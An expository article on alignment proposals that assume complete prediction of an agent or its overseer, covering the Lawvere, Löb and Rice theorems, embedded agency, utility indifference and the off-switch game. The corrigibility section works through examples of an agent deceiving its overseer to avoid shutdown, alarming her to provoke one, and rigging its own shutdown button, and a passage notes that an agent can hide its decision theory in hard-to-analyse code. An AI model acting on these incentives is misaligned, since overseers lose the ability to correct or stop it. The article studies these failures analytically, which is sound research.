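# Alignment proposals that assume an agent can fully predict itself or its overseer

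## What it means to predict an agent completely

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, and to keep them correctable when they do not. Much of its theory concerns agents, which are systems that take in observations and choose actions, usually in pursuit of a goal. A program that books travel, reads the replies and changes its plans is clearly an agent, while a thermostat barely qualifies. The overseer is the person, group or system that judges an agent's work, corrects it or shuts it down. It may be a user, a company's safety team or a second AI model that reads the agent's output.

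Many alignment proposals include a step in which one party predicts another. For example, the agent predicts whether the overseer will press the off switch, or a checker predicts everything the agent will do after release. A proposal can easily treat this prediction as perfect. Complete prediction means a procedure that always gives an answer, is always right, and covers every situation and every system of the kind in question. Nobody has such a procedure for people or AI systems, so it is important to know which proposals need one and which could work with incomplete prediction.

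To predict an agent completely is to know its whole policy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a policy as a map π from observations to actions, with memory counted as part of the observation. A policy therefore includes the agent's responses to situations that never arise. A self-model is whatever an agent uses to predict its own present or future behaviour, whether exact or approximate. A language model's self-model may be only the ability to answer correctly when asked how it would reply to a given prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this ability from introspection, which would require explicit awareness of the model's own processing.

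### Why alignment proposals need predictions

In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who wants to run an AI system safely has to know beforehand whether its behaviour will tend to produce acceptable outcomes. These might be outcomes in which humanity survives, for instance, or just those in which the system does not lie to its operators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem. They consider it more basic than the problem of giving a system good values, because knowing that a system has good values already means knowing something about what it will do.

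Knowing an agent's goal can let us predict where its actions will lead without predicting each action. Someone watching AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, cannot name its next move but can be confident that the move will bring it closer to winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety does not require predicting every output, but they object that we still need some way to know the goal. If "goal" is shorthand for what the system tends to do, then we must already be able to predict its behavior to know its goal. If the system learned its goal in training, its designers still have to find out what it learned. A robot that learned to reach a red square in a maze may have acquired a preference for red floors, and may start painting once it gets hold of red paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a goal written directly into the machine would solve this problem, but they see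 no sign that the most promising systems have one or soon will. This part of their case seems right, and it does not depend on the more pessimistic argument they build on it.

Developers and regulators also ask for predictions, but under other names, such as safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. Such an argument is hard to make for general-purpose systems, which often work in what the report calls open-ended domains, where developers cannot anticipate and test every use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they will behave once deployed. Computer Weekly highlighted the report's admission that even developers often find it difficult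 to predict how a model will behave.

### Who predicts whom

An agent predicts itself whenever a plan has more than one step, because the value of starting a job today depends on what the agent will do tomorrow. It also predicts itself when it considers building a successor, meaning a later, modified or new agent that acts in its place. An agent predicts its overseer when it works out whether a person will approve its answer or shut it down. Research on corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone, depends heavily on such predictions. One AI predicts another in debate, where two systems argue before a judge and each has to anticipate the other's replies. The overseer, or a checker working for the overseer, also predicts the agent, as in certification.

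Demski and colleagues treat trust similarly. They say that one party trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Under this definition, a human's justified trust in an AI system is a version of the alignment problem. An AI system's trust in humans is an aspect of corrigibility, because a system that is willing to let people act has no motive to interfere when they try to change it. This kind of trust requires some prediction of the other party's behavior, but may require far less than predicting its whole policy.

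The directions can also depend on one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a regress between two agents that learn about each other, in which I predict your behaviour, which depends on your prediction of mine, which depends on my prediction of yours. The same regress can arise between a person and an AI system if the person decides whether to intervene partly by guessing how the system will react.

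Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to derive a limit on outside checkers from a limit on self-prediction. If a fairly simple procedure could tell with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will do harm, the system could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They argue that this is impossible because a decision depends on weighing reasons and no shorter process can replace that weighing, so no such procedure exists. They allow that an outsider with enough knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but the calculation would take far more work than the choice.

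The argument is only suggestive, since its main premise is an intuition that its proponents say they cannot derive from first principles. It also has little force when the agent would never seriously consider the harmful act. For example, a vegetarian knows before opening the menu that she will not order the steak, but she still has to decide what to eat.

### Grades of prediction

Between complete prediction and ignorance there is a good deal of room.

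| Grade | What the predictor has | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The right answer for every situation and every system of the kind | A friend who could tell you, without ever being wrong or declining to answer, what anyone would order in any restaurant |
| Exact over a finite horizon | Every action up to a fixed point, and nothing after it | The chart on a washing machine gives each step of the next fifty minutes |
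| Probabilistic | Odds for each possible action or outcome | The forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain |
| Black-box access | Answers to the questions someone actually asks, with no view of the mechanism | A diner gets to know a cook by ordering dishes and never enters the kitchen |
| General property only | A fact that holds of the behaviour as a whole, without the particular actions | A passenger trusts a taxi driver to reach the station without knowing which streets the driver will take |

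This order is approximate because black-box access gives exact answers only for the inputs a tester tries. Whether it is more useful than a set of probabilities depends on how many inputs there are and whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

The "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires only probabilistic prediction, not certainty about the future. Its predictor estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed body of data. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of specific harms from each candidate action, including releasing the predictor's own answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by more than a threshold α. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the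 probability of harm. If releasing the answer raises the estimated chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent, for example, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so the system releases it only if α is at least that large. The guarantee is relative to what the data support, so a hazard that the data give no hint of can still get through.

Much of the theory of successors aims for knowledge of general properties. Demski and colleagues draw on earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff for what they call the Vingean principle: trust in a successor has to rest on its general properties, because nobody can foresee its particular actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a driver who plans the route into a new city but not each step on foot. Keeping to general properties is harder than it looks. One assumption in *Understanding Trust* requires an agent to estimate the value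 of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and calls it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

### Where the assumption hides

Hardly any proposal announces that it needs complete prediction. The requirement usually enters through an idealisation that looks harmless.

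A proposal can assume complete self-prediction without stating it, by assuming that an agent will act optimally. Suppose a delivery robot decides whether to accept a job today on the assumption that it will act optimally tomorrow. This is a stronger assumption than it would be in ordinary speech, because standard Bayesian decision theory also assumes the robot knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can work out which action will be optimal. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, on those terms, knowing that one's future self is rational amounts to knowing in advance the particular policy it will follow.

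Unlimited computation has a similar effect in debate. A debater with unlimited computing power can work through every reply its opponent could make before making its first statement. This works when the opponent is a fixed, simpler program. But if the opponent has the same power, and each runs the other's program to predict its move, neither run ever finishes. If the debate has a fixed order of turns and a last turn, an analyst can avoid this loop by working backwards from the end, but the debaters then need to know how the judge would rule after every possible exchange.

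Some decision theories tell an agent to choose its whole policy at once, picking the π that maximises E(u | π\* = π), the utility u it expects supposing that its own policy, π\*, is π. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defends this as an ideal, arguing that an agent choosing among policies outperforms one that reasons only from what it has just observed, whenever the two approaches disagree. But the ideal, even if it is a good one, presupposes foresight that no agent has, because supposing a policy fixes the agent's response to every observation it could ever receive. With only two actions and 300 possible observations, there are 2³⁰⁰ policies to compare, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build powerful agents this way, since a real agent has to do fresh thinking when it meets a new situation.

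A proposal may also treat the overseer as a function, writing H(x) for what a person will say when shown the output x, and let the agent use H to choose x. To select the letter its user would like best out of all possible drafts, an assistant needs to know the user's verdict on drafts the user will never read. Because H depends only on x, it also can't represent a user who answers differently on a bad day, or after learning that the assistant has a model of them.

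### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In each of these cases, the agent looks up its own future behavior, or another party's, as if from the outside. Demski and Garrabrant call this picture of agency dualistic and illustrate it with Alexei, a character playing a video game. The game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels, and Alexei can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the same structure. It considers every computable environment, but none of them contains AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

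Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent living in the real world. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, she is smaller than they are, and no controller or screen separates her from them. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." To model her world in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and that self-model would need to be as big as she is.

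Emmy would have trouble with a complete model of her environment even if she had room for it. Her choice is part of the environment, so if she knew the environment completely, she would know what she was going to do. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and is certain that she will take the ten. To compare the options in the usual Bayesian way, she needs the probability of each outcome given each action, which is P(outcome and action) divided by P(action). For the five-dollar bill, P(action) is zero, so the probability of each outcome is undefined and she can't make the comparison.

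Philosophers made much the same distinction in an older debate about determinism. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) define external predictability as the ability of an observer outside the universe, who knows its initial state U₀ and its law f, to calculate any later state as f(U₀). Embedded predictability is the same ability in a subsystem of that universe, such as a person or a computer. They argue that determinism guarantees external predictability but not embedded predictability, even for a subsystem with unlimited computing power, because a prediction made inside the world is itself an event there and can affect what it predicts. Agents, overseers and checkers are all embedded. A checker who runs a copy of the agent on a sealed machine and tells the agent nothing comes closest to the outside observer.

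An embedded agent can learn to predict itself under some conditions. Meulemans and colleagues design agents that hold probabilistic beliefs about a universe that includes them, and that predict their own actions together with their next observations. These predictions provably converge on the truth if the true universe is among the agent's initial hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues describe this condition as difficult to meet.

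Exact prediction faces an obstacle that neither better hypotheses nor a faster computer would remove. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road while the crew building it can see the map and tries to prove the map wrong. The next section states three theorems, by Lawvere, Löb and Rice, that set exact limits on prediction and self-trust.

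## What Lawvere, Löb and Rice each rule out

As with the mapmaker and the road crew, no set of predictions can be right about everyone if a party can look up the prediction of its own action and then do something else. Lawvere's theorem states this precisely. Löb's theorem is about proof, and limits how far a set of axioms can be used to prove that everything that follows from it is true. Rice's theorem is about checkers that take in any program and report on its behaviour. The three theorems have different premises and leave different things possible, though people often cite them interchangeably as proof that AI systems are unpredictable.

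### Lawvere's theorem and the contrary program

Lawvere (2006, reprinted from 1969), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, proves one theorem that covers famous arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski. The proof uses category theory, a general theory of structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates the theorem with ordinary sets and functions, which are all we need here.

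Take two sets, A and B, and a table P with one row and one column for each member of A. The entry in row a and column b, written P(a,b), is a member of B. Each row is therefore a function from A to B, because it assigns a member of B to every column. A fixed point of a map f from B to B is a value y that f leaves unchanged, so that f(y) = y. Lawvere's theorem is then:

If every function from A to B is a row of the table, then every map from B to B has a fixed point.

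To prove it, we apply an arbitrary f to each entry on the diagonal of the table, which gives a function g(a) = f(P(a,a)). Every function from A to B is a row, so g is some row r, which means P(r,b) = g(b) for every b. Setting b = r gives P(r,r) = g(r) = f(P(r,r)), so P(r,r) is a fixed point of f.

The theorem has constructive uses. For example, nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* mentions fixed-point combinators, which let a programmer define a function in terms of itself. For prediction, we need the theorem's contrapositive. If some map from B to B has no fixed point, the table can't contain every function. Lawvere points out that this is the familiar diagonal argument.

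Let B = {act, refrain}, and let f be the swap, which turns "act" into "refrain" and "refrain" into "act". The swap has no fixed point, so every table of acts and refrainings leaves out at least one function. The proof also shows how to build a missing one. Suppose a table forecasts what each of three programs will do when someone feeds it the code of program 1, 2 or 3:

| | Given code 1 | Given code 2 | Given code 3 |
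|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **act** | refrain | act |
| Program 2 | act | **act** | refrain |
| Program 3 | refrain | refrain | **refrain** |
| Diagonal, reversed | refrain | refrain | act |

The bottom row differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second and from program 3 in the third. We could add it to the table as program 4, but reversing each entry on the longer table's diagonal would give another missing row.

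So far we have found only a missing function, and we want a program. Suppose P is a program that takes any code a and any input b and always forecasts correctly whether a will act or refrain on b. Then anyone can write a contrary program that takes some code b as input, runs P(b,b) and does the opposite of what P forecasts. Call its code c. When it runs on c, it acts if P(c,c) is "refrain" and refrains if P(c,c) is "act". The forecast is wrong either way, so P can't exist. The contrary program is just a few lines of code wrapped around the predictor, and it doesn't need free will or randomness.

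A predictor can't avoid the trap by refusing to answer when a program is given its own code as input. Yanofsky shows that the altered entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. A programmer could add a comment to a copy of the contrary program's code and use that as the input. The program then strips out the comment and looks up the forecast for the code that remains.

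Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, holds that the philosophers' version of this puzzle has no bearing on determinism and shows only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. This seems fair about determinism, since the contrary program is entirely deterministic. Yanofsky describes such results as limitations rather than paradoxes, and this limitation is still useful to someone designing a safety scheme, who might otherwise spend years trying to build a predictor with no exceptions.

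### What the contradiction needs

The argument against the predictor P uses five conditions, and the contradiction disappears if any one of them fails.

1. The predicted party can obtain the prediction before it acts, either because someone reveals it or because the party works it out.
2. The party's reaction to the prediction has no fixed point, so that it does something else whatever the prediction is.
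3. The predictor always answers.
4. The predictor is always right.
5. The predictor covers the whole class of systems in question, including contrary ones.

Conditions 3 to 5 together make up complete prediction. An alignment proposal is inconsistent if it assumes complete prediction in a setting where an agent could learn the prediction and defy it. Any other proposal must drop at least one of the five conditions, and we can ask what it loses as a result.

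Keeping a prediction secret can stop the agent from using it to do the opposite. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines that Alice predicts Bob's choice, seals the prediction in an envelope and lets him open it only after he has chosen. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out Alice being right every time. But hiding the prediction isn't enough if Bob can work it out himself. Rummens and Cuypers discuss a version of the puzzle, due to the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which the predicted party has the same information and abilities as the predictor and makes the same calculation. Similarly, if a company hides a checker's verdict from an AI agent but the agent can read the checker's code, it can run the code to get the verdict.

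A predictor may also know what another party will do but be unable to announce it correctly. Rummens and Cuypers consider a party that does the opposite of whatever the predictor announces. They suppose that the predictor announces a default, say "refrain", whenever it can find no consistent forecast. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can work out that the party will act. But if the predictor announced "act" instead, the party would refrain.

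Whether a revealed prediction can come true depends on how the agent reacts to it. Rummens and Cuypers write the requirement as P = f(P), where P is now the announced prediction and f gives the action that follows it. With two options, the agent can react in only four ways: always act, always refrain, comply or defy. Only defiance has no fixed point. If an agent always acts, "act" is the right prediction whether or not the agent hears it. If it complies, either prediction would come true, so the predictor decides what happens by choosing which one to announce. An overseer might prefer a slightly less predictable agent to one that follows any prediction it hears.

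Equations of this kind have a solution for most possible reactions, although Rummens and Cuypers treat compliance as an exceptional case and expect that there will generally be no solution. With n options, the share of possible reactions that have no fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25 percent for two options, about 30 percent for three and never more than about 37 percent. But an agent's reactions aren't random draws, and an agent with a reason to defy its overseer may deliberately act against the prediction. Announcing odds instead of a definite action can restore a fixed point, as the section on agents with a probabilistic model of themselves explains.

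In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system accurate if it is right whenever it answers, and allow it to output "don't know". They describe a program that runs the system on the program's own code. The program loops forever if the system says that it always halts, and stops at once otherwise. An accurate system can't say "always halts", because the program would then loop forever. So the program stops at once, which means that "does not always halt" would also be false. The system has to answer "don't know", yet anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program halts. Developers could retrain the system to handle this program, but a new program built the same way around the retrained system would cause the same problem.

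A predictor can also be consistent if it sometimes makes mistakes. How often it has to be wrong depends on how common the hard cases are. According to *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, only a few short programs run for an enormous time and then stop. A predictor could therefore run a program for a long time, guess "never halts" if it was still going, and seldom be wrong about a program picked at random. But an adversary who picks the program and knows how the predictor works can look for the rare failures.

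Allowing small errors in every case still leaves programs on which the system must abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan relax the accuracy requirement so that, when a system answers "halts" with some probability p, the program's true chance of halting only has to be within 0.25 of p. For any such system that always finishes running, they construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. The proof relies on sampling the system's answers to estimate the probability of a particular answer.

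The remaining option is to narrow the class of programs. The programming languages Idris and Coq have type systems, sets of rules about how the parts of a program may fit together, that can guarantee that every program they accept will halt. Nobody needs to solve the halting problem for such a class, but the class excludes some useful programs. By the same diagonal argument, it excludes its own complete predictor. If a programmer could write that predictor in the restricted language, a few more lines would turn it into a contrary program.

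### Computers with a limited number of steps

Some people dismiss these results because real computers are finite, and they have a point. If a program has to finish within T steps, we can run it for T steps and see what it does, so its behaviour is never uncomputable. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, discusses this objection using the example of a dog that must flee or fight. If the dog has not decided to flee by a certain time, it has to fight, so failing to decide counts as a decision to fight and there is always a decision to predict.

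But the contrary program also has a bounded version. Suppose a predictor Q is right about every program that runs for at most T steps, and always finishes within T − c steps itself, where c is the small, fixed number of steps needed to start Q and reverse its answer. A contrary program can then run Q on its own code, reverse the answer and finish within T steps. Q is wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption. So a predictor that is right about all programs that run for at most T steps must sometimes take more than T − c steps. If T is a million and c is 50, no predictor can be right about all of these programs and always finish within 999,950 steps.

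Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version for systems that may abstain. For every T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and a short proof of this whose length does not grow with T. But an accurate system that runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a constant, has to answer "don't know" when asked whether that program halts within T steps.

Lloyd proves that any general method for predicting what T-step deciders will do must sometimes take longer than T steps, but also writes as though predicting a decision always took at least as much effort as making it. This does not follow, because the bound applies only to methods that have to cover every T-step program. A program that counts to a billion and then acts takes a billion steps, but anyone who reads its code can predict the result in a few seconds.

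Sung (2026) gives a more intuitive explanation in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, which is that simulating T steps takes at least T steps and reporting the result takes one more. This assumes that simulation is the only way to find out what a program does. The diagonal argument doesn't need that assumption, because it turns any proposed shortcut into a program on which the shortcut fails.

A predictor needs only a little more computing power than the program it predicts. Aaronson notes that a program running for about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps, where n is the length of the input. *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* (2016) reviews the standard construction, which simulates t steps in at most a constant times t log t steps. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so simulating a million steps takes at most about 20 million steps times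 the constant. An overseer with a somewhat larger computer than the agent's can therefore predict the agent exactly if the overseer has the agent's code and all of its inputs.

The overseer's larger computer helps only if the agent has to work out the prediction itself. If the agent is told the prediction, it can do the opposite with hardly any computation, so even an overseer with a thousand times the agent's computing power still has to keep its predictions from reaching the agent.

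Similar limits hold without any assumptions about computers. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, models a predictor as any physical device that can be set to a yes-or-no question and then gives an answer. The limits hold even in a finite universe with no chaotic processes, and even for devices more powerful than any possible computer. One of them concerns two devices that predict each other, where the question put to one places no restriction on the question put to the other. Suppose the first device is asked whether the second will answer yes, and the second is asked whether the first will answer no. If the first is right, their answers are the same, and if the second is right, their answers are different, so at least one device is wrong. This matters for any scheme in which two parties must predict each other perfectly.

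Finite problems can also be far too large to solve. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) considers the problem of deciding whether a machine that can branch at each step has any path that halts within n steps. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. A machine that makes 100 two-way choices has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. The branches could be the replies an AI agent might get from its users. An overseer can quickly follow one conversation to its end, but finding out whether any possible conversation ends badly may take too long to be feasible.

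### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is about formal theories. A formal theory is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Let T now stand for a theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic. Since numbers can encode proofs, T contains a sentence, written □P, which expresses that T proves P. The theorem is as follows:

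If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The premise □P → P means only that if T proves P, then P is true. We would hope this holds for any theory worth using, but T can prove it only when T already proves P.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Yanofsky derives the tool for building one, the diagonal lemma, from Lawvere's theorem. It gives us a sentence C for which T proves C ↔ (□C → P). In words, C is equivalent to "if T proves C, then P". We also need three standard facts about □. If T proves X, it also proves □X. T proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, so is Y. And T proves □X → □□X. The argument then goes like this:

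1. By the choice of C, T proves C → (□C → P).
2. T therefore proves □C → □(□C → P).
3. T also proves □C → □□C. Combining this with step 2, T proves □C → □P.
4. The premise of the theorem is that T proves □P → P, so T proves □C → P.
5. But □C → P is equivalent to C, so T proves C.
6. T therefore proves □C and, by step 4, P.

If C referred to its own truth instead of its provability, much the same reasoning would prove any sentence. Yanofsky calls that version Löb's paradox and suspects that the diagonal lemma must be restricted to prevent it. The provability version isn't paradoxical, because T can express which sentences T proves but, as Tarski showed, a consistent theory of this kind can't express which sentences are true.

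Now let P be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem limits an agent's ability to justify general trust in its own proofs. Suppose an agent approves a bridge design only when it has a proof in T that the bridge will hold, and it wants to adopt the rule that whatever T proves is true. To justify this rule in T, it would have to prove □P → P for every sentence P, including the false ones. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove the false sentences too. The agent can still check any proof it has, line by line, and accept the conclusion. It could also use a stronger theory to prove that T is trustworthy, but it would then face the same problem with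 the stronger theory.

The difficulty arises when the agent has to approve proofs that nobody has found yet. This happens when it builds a successor that will use the same axioms and act on its own proofs. A later section covers this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem does not itself limit prediction. An agent can find out what a theorem-proving program will print in its next million steps by running it for that many steps. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt proofs in T, since T may be entirely reliable even though it can't prove that it is. And it does not directly bear on trust based on experience. An engineer can trust a method because it has worked on the last 500 bridges, without claiming a proof that it always will.

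### Rice's theorem and the checking of programs

A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it halts on every input, rather than how its code is written, such as whether it contains a loop. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is that no program can take arbitrary code and always report correctly whether that code has a given non-trivial semantic property.

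The usual proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. Suppose a program H could decide, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually halts on x. We could then write a program that takes p as input, runs H(p,p), loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When we run this program on its own code, it halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H cannot exist. The construction is the same as the contrary program's, with halting and looping in place of acting and refraining.

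Suppose a checker R can always tell whether a program will ever email a certain file. Let M be a program that does email it. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, we write a new program N that first runs p on x in a sealed simulation, where nothing p does has any outside effect. If the simulation ends, N then behaves exactly like M. So N emails the file if p halts on x, and otherwise stays in the simulation forever and never emails it. Running R on N would therefore tell us whether p halts on x, for any p and x. No program can solve the halting problem, so R can't exist.

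The same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property. If the program that loops forever has the property, we use the property's negation instead. Yanofsky gives a different proof, closer to Lawvere's theorem. It supposes that a checker exists and uses it to define a transformation that replaces every program that has the property with one that lacks it, and vice versa. But by the recursion theorem, some program behaves exactly like its replacement, so that program would both have and lack the property.

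Rice's theorem is about checkers that have to work for all programs. Every such checker fails on some program, but no single program makes every checker fail, because for any given program either the checker that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct, although this doesn't tell us which. People often miss this distinction. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that an AI can't reliably learn another AI's decision theory, or even its own, by studying source code. It also discusses whether this would prevent one agent from blackmailing another.

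The replies to the post correct the mistake. One points out that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts, even though halting is undecidable for programs in general. Another notes that machine-made proofs that programs halt are routine in Idris and Coq. A third objects that if the argument worked, nobody could establish any property of any program, which is plainly false. These replies are right, but they help most when whoever wrote the code wants others to understand it. An agent that wants to hide its decision theory can choose code that is hard to analyse, and by Rice's theorem there are programs that any given checker can't handle.

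Löb's theorem implies that a theory T can't prove some true facts about individual programs. For example, a program might search through every proof in T and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program runs forever, but T can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The program is short and easy to understand. The obstacle comes from the choice of axioms, and a stronger theory may be able to prove that the program never halts.

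A checker can avoid the conflict with Rice's theorem by approving a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. If its proofs are sound, it will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. Panigrahy and Sharan show that if a checker that looks for predefined harmful states is accurate, always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself, there is a harmless program that it can't recognise as harmless. People who trust the checker can easily prove that this program is harmless. A safety team may find rejecting some harmless programs acceptable, since it can ask the developer to rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to verify.

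Rice's theorem is also the wrong result to cite against an AI system with a fixed limit on its running time. A language model that has to stop after a set number of words always halts, and in principle its developers could check its response to every prompt up to a given length. In practice, there are too many prompts to check. Models read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

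## Corrigibility and the agent's model of the person at the switch

The simplest thing for an agent to predict about its overseer is whether she will press the off switch. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to care, since it will usually achieve less once it is off. Researchers working on corrigibility try to design agents that don't act on that reason. The main proposals differ in how much the agent has to know about the overseer, and some stop working if the agent knows too much.

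### Five criteria and a compensation term

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduce the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function, meaning a numerical score for outcomes, such that an agent maximising its expected score meets five criteria:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
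3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the overseer has pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers supply a utility N for normal work and a utility S that rewards shutting down. If the agent simply uses N when nobody presses the button and S when someone does, the size of the shutdown reward affects whether it has an incentive to deceive the overseer. Suppose that normal work has a utility of 100, shutting down has a utility of 20, and the overseer will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can deceive her, which reduces the utility of its work by 5 and lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 if it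 is honest and 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 if it deceives her.

If the programmers raise the shutdown reward to 150, the agent does better by alarming her. Suppose alarming her raises the probability of a press to 0.9 and also lowers the agent's reward by 5 if she doesn't press the button. Alarming her is then worth 144.5, compared with 125 for behaving normally. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with such options will give up some reward to deceive its overseer if the shutdown reward is low enough, and to provoke a press if it is high enough.

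Utility indifference is an attempt to remove both incentives. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would just take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it was somehow indifferent to being blown up. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives N if there is no press and S + f(a) if there is one, where a is its first action and f is a compensation term:

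f(a) = E(N | no press, a) − E(S | press, a)

The term f gives the agent the reward it would have expected without the press, minus the reward it expects from shutting down. In the example with a shutdown reward of 20, f is 100 − 20 = 80 for honesty and 95 − 20 = 75 for deception. Honesty is therefore worth 100 and deception 95 whether or not the press occurs, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to make shutdown less likely.

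To compute f, the agent has to estimate what else will be true in the cases where the overseer presses the button and in the cases where she doesn't. It also has to predict its own second action, because the value of N or S depends on that action. It can work out the second action before computing f, even though it chooses that action to maximise a utility that includes f. This is possible because f depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to every later option and can't change which is best.

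This requires only expectations, not exact predictions, and the overall probability of a press doesn't affect the result. If the agent uses the same beliefs to compute f and to choose its action, it will be indifferent even if those beliefs are wrong. Errors matter more if the programmers set the compensation in advance. For instance, an agent that later wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than the compensation covers. In a longer interaction, the agent needs a separate term for every partial history, so there are many more expectations to estimate.

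The formula fails if the agent is sure that the overseer won't press the button, because "press" then has probability zero and E(S | press, a) is undefined. The value of taking the five-dollar bill in Demski and Garrabrant's example is undefined for the same reason.

Utility indifference still fails some of the criteria, and better predictions would not help. Suppose the agent is writing software for the machines on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept any loss of N to do so, however low S would be if the machines kept running. The compensation term makes up for the loss in S, so the agent has no reason to avoid that loss. This violates the fourth criterion, which a later section on self-trust treats as a question of tiling.

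The agent may also arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so E(N | no press) is 10, and the compensation term gives the agent an expected 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if planning to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. Knowing more about the overseer can make this worse. If the agent learns that she tends to shut it down after events it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency.

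### The off-switch game

Utility indifference is meant to stop the agent from caring about the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead try to give the agent a reason to want the overseer's decision. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing her exact utility function. It can take an action without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. She can't write down her utility function, but she knows whether this action would be good for her.

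Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. The robot therefore waits and has no reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

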